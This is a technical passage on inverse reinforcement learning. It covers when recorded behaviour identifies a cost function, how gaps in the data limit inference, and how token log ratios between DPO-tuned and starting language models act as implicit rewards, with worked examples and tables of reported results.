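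Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents with the same cost but different dynamics or discount factors. Each agent's ratio expresses the cost in terms of that agent's own value function. Setting the two expressions equal gives linear equations in the two value functions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail. If shaping the cost with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same function, that function is also consistent with the recordings.

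Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into a computable test. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. They stack the resulting blocks for all actions into one matrix. With n states, the cost is unique up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 squares when the two environments differed only in how often a move went astray.

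If only the discount factor differs, the condition on the dynamics is the same as for a cost that depends on the state alone. To see why, suppose φ₁ and φ₂ change the cost identically under γ₁ and γ₂. Rearranging gives

φ₁(x) − φ₂(x) = E[ γ₁φ₁(x′) − γ₂φ₂(x′) ] for every action

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the condition holds only if γ₁φ₁ − γ₂φ₂ is constant. The equation then implies that φ₁ − φ₂ is constant too. Since the two discount factors differ, φ₁ and φ₂ must each be constant.

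Two people with the same aims and a known difference in patience are hard to find. Changes in dynamics are more common, and Rolland and colleagues point out that the two experts can be one person who adapts as conditions change. The analyst must still assume that the person's aims stayed the same.

### The constant and the temperature

Most of these results leave a constant undetermined. If φ equals k everywhere, V rises by k and the cost of every step rises by (1 − γ)k. With γ = 0.99, an extra cost of 1 per step raises V by 100. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total cost. It can change which is best if the analyst reuses the cost in a task that ends. For example, adding 5 minutes to every road on the driver's map would make the ring road, at 15 minutes, faster than the high street and bridge, at 17, because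 the second route gains 5 minutes twice.

An unknown λ also leaves the scale of the costs undetermined, but one known difference between costs fixes it. In the example with two exits, the log ratios of L and R differ by 2. If the analyst knows that the exits cost 0 and 2, λ must be 1.

### Are cost and value unique in linearly solvable problems?

Dvijotham and Todorov write that in linearly solvable MDPs the policy uniquely defines the cost and the value function, which they present as an advantage over ordinary MDPs. The assumptions that the cost depends only on the state and that transition probabilities can be chosen freely are strong, but they don't always make the cost and value function unique.

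To test the claim, add φ to V in the transition form of the identity:

log( π*(y|x) / p(y|x) ) = V(x) − q(x) − V(y)

The ratios stay the same if q(x) rises by φ(x) − φ(y) for every state y that can follow x, which is possible only if φ has the same value at all those states. The ratio therefore fixes the differences in V among states that share a predecessor, and among states connected through a chain of such groups, but it does not fix the overall level of V within each connected group.

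In the example with two exits, L and R both follow S, so the ratio fixes the gap of 2 between their values. But no state leads to S. Raising V(S) from 1.566 to 4.566 and q(S) from 1 to 4 leaves V(S) − q(S) at 0.566, and no ratio changes. In the longer example used for OptV, the three groups of states are S and M, which both follow A; L and R; and A alone. This is why the analyst needed the costs of both M and L, and still could not recover the cost of A.

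The ratio fixes a single objective, up to a constant, if every state has a predecessor and the sets of successors overlap enough to connect all the states. Dvijotham and Todorov's grid world meets this condition because its agent can move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally. The model of worms on a temperature gradient also meets it, because its Gaussian noise lets any state follow any other.

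For a pendulum, the ratio alone does not fix a single objective. In Dvijotham and Todorov's continuous problems, noise enters only through the controls, and a motor acts on the pendulum's velocity. In the discrete-time version, the current angle and velocity determine the next angle, and only the next velocity is random. All the states that can follow a given state therefore have the same angle, so adding any function of the angle to V leaves the ratios unchanged. The matching change in cost adds an amount for swinging one way and subtracts it for swinging back. Assuming that the cost at each angle is the same for both directions of motion would exclude such changes. Without such an assumption, the very accurate policy that OptV recovered for the pendulum does not guarantee an equally accurate value function.

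### Predicting behaviour without a unique cost

Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts is enough to identify the cost. For example, suppose rain adds an amount d to the driver's cost at each step. It adds the same amount on every route, so the driver's choices don't depend on d, and the analyst can't recover it by recording more drivers or climates.

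For the same reason, d doesn't matter for predicting the driver's choices in another climate. It would matter only if the driver could influence the weather or choose where to work. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when experts in two environments are enough to find the optimal policy in a third. They find that this works exactly when recording an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the possible costs any further, a condition they express as another rank test.

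One experiment used a grid with 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent. Recordings of experts in four environments with different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for other winds, although the reward remained ambiguous. Another experiment used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, so the firm's reward was not unique, but recordings of experts in two environments with mild fluctuations were enough to predict behaviour in one with fluctuations at least 15 times larger. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the recordings determined it exactly, with no free constant.

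Similar results hold for controllers whose actions aren't random. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies a controller that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. The system is linear and the cost is quadratic, possibly with linear terms. The cost has no term for departing from a reference, so there is no λ, but multiplying the whole cost by a positive number still leaves the controller's actions unchanged. Jin and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing the overall size of the control cost.

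The first action of each plan has the form u = Mx + b, so recordings can determine at most the entries of M and b. With n state variables and m controls, this is m(n + 1) numbers, or mn if the cost has no linear terms. If the cost has more unknown parameters than this, recordings can't determine it uniquely. If the analyst knows the quadratic terms but not the linear ones, more recordings add no information after the first exact one. The linear terms on both state and control remain undetermined, but every cost that fits that recording predicts the correct action in every state.

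When the quadratic terms are unknown, costs that fit the recordings may disagree at some states, but they agree throughout the affine hull of the recorded states, which is the smallest point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains them all. The analyst can therefore predict actions there without knowing which cost is right. This guarantee applies only to the same system and planning horizon.

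In a numerical test, Jin and colleagues recorded eight actions from a controller that planned ten steps ahead, then predicted the actions of controllers with the same cost function but shorter horizons.

| Method | Mean error, 4 steps ahead | Mean error, 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the cost and plan again | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Infer the cost, treating the recording as one long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
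| Copy the recorded policy | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The unknown cost matrix had three independent entries, but the policy had only two, because there were two state variables and one control. By the paper's counting rule, the cost could not be unique. This probably explains why the best method made errors even with exact data, and why adding 5% noise to the recorded actions hardly changed those errors. One of the many costs that fitted the recordings was still much more useful than a copy of the policy.

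### Choosing one cost by convention

An analyst who can't justify any of these assumptions can still adopt a rule for choosing among the costs that fit. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the smallest. With a uniform reference and in terms of costs, they pick the φ that minimises

E[ ( −λ log π*(a|x) + φ(x) − γ E[φ(x′)] )² ]

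where the outer average is over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. The minimum is unique because, measured by this average, the shaping term is always at least 1 − γ times as large as φ itself. Only φ = 0 therefore has no effect on the cost.

Belomestny and colleagues say that this rule selects a representative cost but does not remove the ambiguity. The representative can be quite different from the true cost. For example, someone who hates rain, has no control over it and has no other preferences will choose uniformly among actions, so the rule assigns a cost of zero to everything. If that person could later move somewhere dry, the recovered cost would predict indifference.

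The rule has a statistical advantage over GenPQR, whose error bound grows with the effective horizon. When the transition probabilities are known, the rule finds the smallest cost by projection, which can't enlarge errors in the log policy. The effective horizon matters again when the analyst has to approximate the transition probabilities. Even an estimate that is close to the representative may still be far from the true cost.

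In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) assume that the transition probabilities are known and that the cost is a weighted sum of known features, and they find the weights by convex optimisation. They prove that their method is *consistent*, here meaning that the recorded actions become optimal for the recovered cost as the recordings accumulate and the approximation becomes finer. The recovered weights approach the true ones only if the solution is unique, and they leave the conditions for uniqueness to future research.

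Their example shows how much this can leave undetermined. An agent that never pushes is optimal both for a cost of a² and for a cost of a⁴, where a is the strength of the push. Suppose the agent must choose between a push of strength 2 and a penalty of 10. The push has a cost of 4 under a², so the agent would push, but a cost of 16 under a⁴, so it would accept the penalty. The recovered cost may still be useful for moderate changes. In tests on an inverted pendulum, controllers based on it handled unfamiliar states and errors in the model of the pendulum better than behaviour cloning did.

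## What do gaps in the recordings do to the answer?

The conditions for a unique objective assume that the analyst knows the ratio for every action and where every action leads, but recordings usually leave some actions out. The *support* of a policy is the set of state–action pairs it reaches with positive probability. Recorded trips contain no evidence about pairs outside the recorded policy's support, however many trips the analyst collects.

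### A bridge that nobody crossed

Suppose the delivery driver takes each road equally often at junction A but always takes the detour at B. The reference b is an even split at both junctions, and λ is 1 minute. As before, the analyst multiplies each exponentiated cost by b/μ.

| Route from A | Trips | Minutes | b/μ | exp(−minutes) × b/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.0000454 |
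| High street and detour | 4 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.0000002 |
| High street and bridge | 0 | 7 | undefined | no trips |

No trip crossed the bridge, so the calculation never computes the bridge's ratio, which would be 0.5/0. The average over the eight trips gives V(A) = 10.69 minutes, while the correct value is 8.29. The estimate consists of 10 minutes for the best recorded route and 0.69 for the charge. Lowering λ can bring the estimate down to 10, but never to 7.

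Nothing in the result shows that the bridge is missing from the recordings. The effective sample size even looks better, at 4.0 of the eight trips, up from 2.4 when two of the trips crossed the bridge and outweighed the rest.

The analyst can detect this gap by averaging b/μ over the recorded trips. The average should be 1, but here it is 0.75, because a quarter of trips under b would cross the bridge. This check works only if the analyst knows b from another source. If b is the recorded policy, every ratio equals 1, and 10.69 is the correct charged value for an agent limited to recorded actions.

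A known minimum cost also bounds V. If no trip can take less than 4 minutes, the missing quarter adds at most 0.25 × exp(−4) to the average, so V(A) lies between 5.38 and 10.69.

A neural network that estimates Q for every action can make the opposite error. With partial coverage, it may assign unrealistically good values to actions that are rare or absent in the data, as *A Tutorial* (2025) explains. A planner that minimises over actions then tends to pick those whose costs are most underestimated. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which judges each action by the worst value consistent with the data. If the ring road takes at most 10.4 minutes with high confidence, and a road with only two recorded trips might take up to 14, a pessimistic planner picks the ring road. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), pessimism lets the learner compete with any single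 policy that the recordings cover well, whereas without it they have to cover every policy the learner might consider. Pessimism still can't find a faster route that the recordings omit.

### Which costs remain possible?

Gaps also affect an analyst who has to infer the cost, because explaining why an agent rejected an action requires knowing where that action would have led. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study an analyst with two fixed data sets. One records an expert whose choices are not random and are optimal in the ordinary sense, without a charge. The other comes from a different policy, possibly a poor one, and shows where actions lead. This second policy must sometimes take the expert's actions in the states the expert visits.

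The analyst wants to find all the costs under which the expert's policy is optimal from the starting point. Suppose the expert driver reaches the customer in 7 minutes by the high street and bridge. A narrow lane also leaves A, but no recorded trip uses it. One candidate cost gives the lane 2 minutes and keeps the other times the same. If the lane leads straight to the customer, the expert should have taken it, so the candidate is wrong. If the lane leads back to A, taking it would add 2 minutes to the trip, so the candidate explains the expert's choice. Recordings of trips on other roads don't show where the lane leads, so the analyst can't tell whether to rule out the candidate.

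Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets that the data can determine. The inner set contains the costs that make the expert optimal under every set of transition probabilities consistent with the recordings. The outer set contains the costs that do so under at least one of them. A cost of 8 minutes for the lane belongs to both sets, since the expert's whole trip takes 7. A cost of 2 minutes belongs only to the outer set. A candidate that gives the ring road 5 minutes belongs to neither if the behavioural data show that the road leads to the customer. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no larger inner set and no smaller outer set can be learned from the same data.

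Poor recordings are also worth keeping because they can fill gaps that expert recordings leave. With expert data alone, a cost function is in the inner set only if it gives the expert's action an immediate cost no higher than that of any alternative in the same state. Suppose an expert avoids a 2-minute lane because it leads into a 20-minute traffic jam. The true cost function then stays out of the inner set until a recording shows the jam, and this expert will never record it.

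With finite data, the transition probabilities are uncertain even for recorded actions. The pessimistic algorithm PIRLO therefore builds a confidence region around the estimated probabilities. It admits a cost to the inner set only if the expert's action is the better choice even under the probabilities in the region that are least favourable to the expert and most favourable to the alternative. For the outer set, it uses the probabilities most favourable to the expert and least favourable to the alternative. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cost in the estimated inner set explains the expert's behaviour, and the estimated outer set contains every cost that does.

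To bring both estimated sets within ε of the best learnable ones, PIRLO needs at most on the order of

S ( H³Z + H⁶/p_E ) / ε² + 1/p_b

behavioural trajectories, for a fixed δ and up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, S is the largest number of states the behaviour policy can reach at any one step, and Z is the number of combinations of state, action and step it can reach. Its smallest probability of reaching a combination on the expert's path is p_E, and p_b is the smallest for any combination it can reach. The term with H⁶ is the price of the inclusion guarantee. With H = 10, Z = 500 and p_E = 0.01, it is 200 times the term with H³. Lazzati and colleagues give no lower bound, so these numbers may overstate the need. The required number of expert trajectories does not depend on ε, because one visit to a state reveals what a non-random expert does there.

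*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures how far the expert falls short of optimal under each candidate cost, whereas a yes-or-no test treats a cost that fails by a second like one that fails by an hour. With partial coverage, this shortfall has a best and a worst case. If the lane costs 2 minutes, the expert's shortfall is between 0 and 5 minutes, and if it costs 6, the shortfall is between 0 and 1. The framework also allows for an expert whose true shortfall lies in a known range, which suits non-optimal recordings better. The required data grow at the same rate in both settings, as H⁴S/(ε²p), where S is now the total number of states and p measures how well the recordings cover the environment.

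Recordings of several non-optimal agents can fill each other's gaps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* tests this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knows how to use only one. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best policy under the inferred reward. With all 20, it fell only 0.043 short, although no individual demonstrator was any better. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the reward to the pooled behaviour. For large problems, the version of the successful method checks the optimality conditions only on recorded transitions, so it can't fill a gap that all the demonstrators share.

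### A learned model with a penalty for uncertainty

For robots with continuous states, listing every compatible cost is impractical. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, look for a single cost instead. They train several neural networks on recorded transitions to predict the next state, and use the networks' uncertainty to set a penalty u(x,a). For each candidate cost, the model agent minimises

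E[ Σ_t γ^t ( c(x_t,a_t) + u(x_t,a_t) + log π(a_t|x_t) ) ]

in the learned model. This is the KL-charged problem with a uniform reference and λ = 1, apart from a constant. The method adjusts c to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible under the resulting policy. To save time, it alternates one improvement of the policy with one adjustment of the cost. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the method as essentially a neural version of the conditional choice probability approach from economics, with a conservative penalty added.

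Zeng and colleagues prove that the learned model needs to be accurate only for state–action pairs that the expert visits. Bringing the expert's log-likelihood within ε of the best achievable requires a number of transitions proportional to the number of those pairs times the number of states the expert visits, divided by ε². This requirement is much weaker than full coverage, but the guarantee concerns the probability of the expert's actions, and many different cost functions can give those actions the same probability.

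A sufficiently flexible cost network can cancel the penalty, because the policy depends on c and u only through their sum. Where u is 2, the network can lower c by 2 and produce the same policy as without a penalty. The penalty therefore affects the fitted policy only to the extent that the network or its training is limited. Wherever the network cancels the penalty, the inferred cost is too low.

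The tests used D4RL, a standard collection of recordings of simulated robots. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from the training that produced that policy, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of that policy and an expert. Each run also used 5,000 expert demonstrations. Higher scores are better.

| Robot | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Best rival | Expert |
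|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 3,073–3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

The method scored best in six of the nine settings, all but the three with the hopper. As the theory predicts, its scores were highest with the medium-expert recordings, which cover the expert's states best. Zeng and colleagues say that it nearly matches the expert there, which is fair for the hopper (95% of the expert's score) and half-cheetah (92%) but generous for the walker (78%). Two of the rivals, behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, learned only from the expert demonstrations, so part of the method's advantage over them may come from its additional data.

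These scores measure the policy. A more direct test of the cost function inferred from the medium-expert recordings used it to label the medium-replay transitions, then ran ordinary offline reinforcement learning on them. The resulting policies performed about as well as those learned directly from the medium-replay recordings. The method does less well when its model of the expert is wrong. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where the experts avoided risk, a method that models the whole distribution of rewards outperformed it.

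### Doing without the model

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, removes both the learned model and the policy. The method alternates between estimating Q and estimating the cost. The Q step uses *conservative Q-learning*, which fits the Bellman equation to recorded transitions and adds a penalty for each recorded action a. In terms of costs, the penalty is

α [ Q(x,a) + log Σ_a′ exp(−Q(x,a′)) ]

where α sets its strength. Minimising it makes recorded actions look cheap compared with all others. The cost step then fits c(x,a) to Q(x,a) − γV(x′), with V(x′) = −log Σ_a′ exp(−Q(x′,a′)).

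The expression in brackets is the negative log-probability of the recorded action under a policy proportional to exp(−Q). Suppose both steps use the same recordings, transitions are predictable and the networks can fit the data exactly. Once the procedure converges, the cost step leaves no error in the Bellman equation, so Q maximises the probability of the recorded actions. In effect, the method clones the recorded behaviour and derives a cost from the clone. This is reasonable when every recording comes from an expert. But the algorithm also allows other transitions in the Q step, and the penalty then makes poor recorded actions appear low-cost too.

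Park tested the method on four simulated robots with either one or ten expert trajectories. With one trajectory, it beat behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods on three of the robots, but ValueDICE did slightly better on the half-cheetah. With ten, Park reports that it matched or beat the other methods on all four. Park presents learning curves instead of a table of scores and does not compare the method with that of Zeng and colleagues, which he criticises as complex. To evaluate each inferred reward, Park trained a new policy in the simulator, where it could try actions missing from the recordings. The experiments therefore don't test whether the method can produce a good policy from the recordings alone.

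One of Park's theorems is that, under the inferred reward, the expert's policy has the highest expected return of all policies. The theorem requires more coverage than the recordings supply, because its proof compares the expert's action with every alternative, while the algorithm fits the cost and Q only to recorded pairs. For any other action, the inferred cost is whatever the network extrapolates. The conservative penalty raises the estimate of Q for such an action but doesn't change its inferred cost or its actual consequences. If the network gives the unrecorded lane a cost of 2 minutes, and the lane leads to the customer, a driver who takes it does better than the expert under the inferred cost. To rule this out, Park would need recordings of the alternatives and what follows them, or a restriction on the cost outside the data.

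The theorem would fail even with full coverage, because Park assumes an expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(−Q). If such an expert takes the bridge 90% of the time and the detour 10%, their costs differ by log 9, or about 2.2, so the expert could lower its average cost by 0.22 by always taking the bridge. The proof doesn't account for this because it requires each recorded action to have probability 1, which can't be true of both roads.

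### How quickly the error falls

When an analyst has a complete transition model, the remaining error comes from the limited number of expert trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the entropy-regularised form of the problem, again with a uniform reference. They assume that the cost is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features and that the analyst can compute the optimal policy for any weights. They also assume that any change in the weights changes the optimal behaviour.

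A later guarantee bounds the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the recovered policy. With n expert trajectories, the amount by which this divergence exceeds that of the best policy any feature weights could produce falls in proportion to 1/n, once n is large enough. Earlier guarantees gave 1/√n, so reducing the error tenfold took a hundred times as many trajectories instead of ten times as many. If transitions are predictable and some weights reproduce the expert exactly, the average KL divergence approaches d/(2n), where d is the number of features. With ten features, this is 0.05 after 100 trajectories and 0.005 after 1,000. Random transitions can increase the constant multiplying 1/n, and it is unknown whether a practical algorithm could avoid this.

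The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, and in the predictable case the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. This error counts changes in the weights more heavily when they affect behaviour strongly, so a cost that hardly affects behaviour can remain very uncertain. At junction B, where the optimal driver rarely takes the detour, estimating the difference between the two roads with a standard error of 0.3 minutes would take about 30,000 trips, although even a poor estimate would hardly change the predicted route.

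The theorem does not require the expert to visit every state, because the analyst already knows the transition probabilities. An analyst who has to estimate them from the same recordings can't rely on this result for actions that nobody recorded.

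## Does the ratio between a tuned language model and its starting model reveal what the tuning rewarded?

An analyst with both a tuned language model and its starting model has no gaps in the data, because the analyst can give both models any text and compute the exact probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The meaning of the ratio of these probabilities depends on how the developers tuned the model.

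Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then often use reinforcement learning to tune it to write responses that score well, for example according to a *reward model* trained on people's judgements. To stop the tuned model from drifting too far, they subtract from the score a charge proportional to its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the charged control problem again, where the state s is the prompt and the response so far, the action a is the next token, and the reference b is the starting model.

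Research on language models uses rewards instead of costs, so all signs now flip. Higher values of r, Q and V are better, and the advantage of a token is Q(s,a) − V(s). The temperature is now written β instead of λ.

### An advantage for every token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the identity between log ratios and advantages to single tokens. If the tuned model π* is optimal for the charged reward,

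β log( π*(a|s) / b(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the text with the new token appended. Appending a token has only one possible result, so V(s′) needs no average, and the optimism that chance can cause doesn't arise. When we add up the equation over a whole response y to a prompt x, the intermediate values cancel. The value after the end of the response is zero, which leaves

β log( π*(y|x) / b(y|x) ) = R(x,y) − V(x)

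where R is the total reward of the response and V(x) is the value of the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "7 × 8 =" and the model writes two digits followed by an end marker. The starting model begins with 5 or 4 equally often. After 5 it writes 6 or 4 equally often, and after 4 it always writes 8. The reward is 2 for "56" and 0 for anything else, given at the end marker, and β is 1. Working backwards gives a value of 2 after "56", log(½e² + ½) = 1.43 after "5", 0 after "4" and 0.95 for the prompt.

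| Token | Starting probability | Tuned probability | Log ratio | r + V(s′) − V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0 + 1.43 − 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 + 2 − 1.43 |
| End marker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 2 |

The log ratios add up to 1.05, which is the reward of 2 minus the prompt's value of 0.95. The whole reward arrives at the end marker, but the end marker's log ratio is zero because the answer is already fixed by then. The 1.05 comes from the two digits that made the answer correct.

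Rafailov and colleagues suggest training web-browsing agents on whole trajectories in the same way. A website or a user supplies part of the text in those trajectories, so the terms for good and bad luck that Oh and colleagues identified would reappear.

### What the two models don't reveal

Even an exact ratio for an optimal model doesn't determine the value of the prompt. If the starting model always answers "2 × 3 =" correctly, tuning with a reward of 2 for the correct answer changes nothing, and the log ratio is zero. For the harder question, the same reward gave a log ratio of 1.05. The ratio can therefore rank responses to one prompt, but it can't compare rewards across prompts unless the analyst knows the reward of at least one response to each prompt.

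The ratio also doesn't show how the reward was divided among the tokens. A developer could wait until the end marker, then give a reward of 2 if the response was 5 6 and 0 if it was 5 4. Or the developer could give 1 for the initial 5, then add 1 for a following 6 or subtract 1 for a following 4. The second scheme is the first with potential shaping applied. Each response gets the same total under both schemes, so they produce the same tuned model.

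β is hidden too, so an analyst who has the two models but no record of the training settings can recover the rewards only in units of β.

The log ratio can be negative even for a response that the tuning did not penalise. Rafailov and colleagues show that, averaged over the starting model's choices, β times the log ratio equals −β KL(b‖π*), which is negative whenever the models differ. In the example, the log ratios of whole responses average −0.45 over the starting model's responses, although no reward is below zero. Developers often prepare the starting model by training it on the responses people preferred. Further tuning must then lower the average log-probability of those responses, a drop that had puzzled practitioners.

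### When the tuned model is not optimal for that reward

Suppose the developers stop tuning early, when the model has learned the second digit but not yet the first. It begins with 5 only 60% of the time, then writes 6 with the optimal probability of 88%. The log ratios of the three responses are now 0.75 for "56", −1.25 for "54" and −0.22 for "48". An analyst would conclude that the tuning penalised "54" more heavily than "48", although both earned zero reward.

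An analyst cannot detect this error from the calculation alone. Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal for some reward, so the calculation produces a reward for every pair of models. The analyst needs other evidence that the training came close to its optimum.

A different training objective also changes what the ratio means. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) values each token by the reward expected if the *starting* model wrote the rest. After a 5, the starting model is right half the time, so writing 5 is worth 1 and writing 4 is worth 0. The optimal model for this objective begins with 5 73% of the time instead of 81%. Its log ratios contain advantages under the starting model, much as a learning agent's first improvement does. Their sum no longer equals total reward minus a constant, because the sum minus the reward is −1.05 for "54" and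 −0.62 for "48".

### Fitting the ratio to people's preferences

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. DPO assumes the usual model of noisy comparisons and replaces each total reward by its log ratio:

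P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π(y₁|x)/b(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x)/b(y₂|x) ) )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The prompt's value cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training adjusts π until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. The log ratio then serves as an *implicit reward*, and the tuned model is optimal for that reward by construction. The remaining question is whether the implicit reward matches what people wanted.

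*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) interprets preference tuning as imitation of the preferred responses. It derives the usual reward-model loss from an imitation objective by replacing the starting model, in one term, with an even mixture of the two responses in each pair. On this reading, the implicit reward measures whatever distinguishes preferred responses from others, which could be accuracy, or length if people happened to prefer longer answers.

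Rafailov and colleagues looked for meaningful token-level rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. For a post about a job offer with a salary of 38k, they altered a correct summary to say that the salary was 250k and the job was a management position. The token log ratios changed mainly at the two errors, even though the training data contained only judgements of whole summaries. They present this as a qualitative result, and a few examples can't show how often the ratios locate errors this way.

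They also tested the prediction that searching for a high-reward response is equivalent to searching for a probable one under the tuned model. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step raised the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. They interpret this as over-optimisation, which suggests that the implicit reward is least reliable for the responses it scores highest.

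### Using the ratio to train other models

If the log ratio is an advantage, it should be useful for training other models. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) tuned a large "teacher" with DPO and kept a copy from before the tuning. At each position in responses written by a small "student", they computed the teacher's log ratio for the likely next tokens. They then trained the student to favour tokens with high log ratios.

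A student model with 1 billion parameters, taught by a model with 8 billion, scored 3.88 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The student scored 3.40 when tuned directly with DPO and 3.74 with the best rival method. The teacher scored 6.26.

In a more informative experiment, Gao and colleagues removed the earlier copy of the teacher, so the student learned only from the tuned teacher's probabilities. The smallest student then won 31.6% of comparisons against the full method, where equal performance would score 50%. Two larger students won 36.6% and 46.2%. Dividing by the earlier copy's probabilities therefore adds useful information, though less for the largest student.

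Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more critical of the ratio in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They argue that a poorly tuned model may give wrong tokens a high probability, and that dividing by the reference model's probability can produce extreme rewards. In their example from a set of school maths problems, the log ratio gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect answer, but not to the amounts of money that determined which was correct. The DPO loss does little to correct this, because rewards that both responses share cancel out.

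Their alternative, Q-RM, trains a separate network to score each token. They tuned a small model with Q-RM and two other reward models, using two reinforcement learning algorithms. All three reward models were the same size and trained on the same preferences. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on two maths tests.

| Reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
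| One score for the whole response | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| Log ratio of each token | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Q-RM | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The small model solved 45.3% before this training, so the log ratio helped. But its advantage over a single score per response depended on the algorithm, and tuning the small model directly with DPO gave 49.0%, better than either log-ratio result. Q-RM's theory is also weak because it drops a term by assuming the optimal model is almost deterministic, whereas a substantial KL penalty keeps that model random.

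Chen and colleagues also found that the log ratio and the whole-response score distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones better than Q-RM did, but training with them produced worse models. A reward can therefore rank whole responses well and still divide credit badly among their tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues try to assign credit to tokens more accurately by comparing the preferred and rejected responses token by token. Once the responses diverge, the two tokens follow different texts, and the values of those texts don't cancel as the prompt's value does in DPO. Their method therefore adds a correction that depends only on the preceding texts. On six general benchmarks, it raised the average score of Llama 3 8B to 70.5, compared with 66.2 for DPO and 67.9 for the best earlier token-level method. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which scored 61.0, compared with 59.3 and 59.7.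 Two quite different estimates of the correction gave almost the same scores. These results support the training method, but they don't test whether the resulting ratios describe people's preferences accurately.

### How well implicit rewards rank new responses

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the log ratio with an *explicit* reward model, which computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. Both started from the same six language models and learned from the same preferences with the same loss. The table shows how often each ranked a pair of responses correctly after training on general chat. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

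| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat responses, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The log ratio did worse than the explicit reward on chat but better on unfamiliar subjects. When both were trained on maths instead, each ranked 97% of new pairs from the same source correctly. On another set of maths problems, the explicit reward reached 98.8%, while the log ratio fell to 51.5%.

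Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the log ratio's dependence on particular tokens. In a controlled test, they trained models to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers substituted paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the log ratio was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

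This result arises partly because probabilities must sum to 1. If tuning raises the probability of "Yes" from 40% to 80% and lowers that of "Sure" from 40% to 10%, the implicit reward of "Sure" is −1.39β, although "Sure" means the same as "Yes". At the exact optimum, two wordings with equal rewards would have equal log ratios. The paraphrase test therefore shows how far a model can be from that optimum on wordings its training didn't include.

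Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counts against one rival explanation, that its task is harder because it has to learn both. The model can score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a billion and δ equals β, it can stay below three in a billion.

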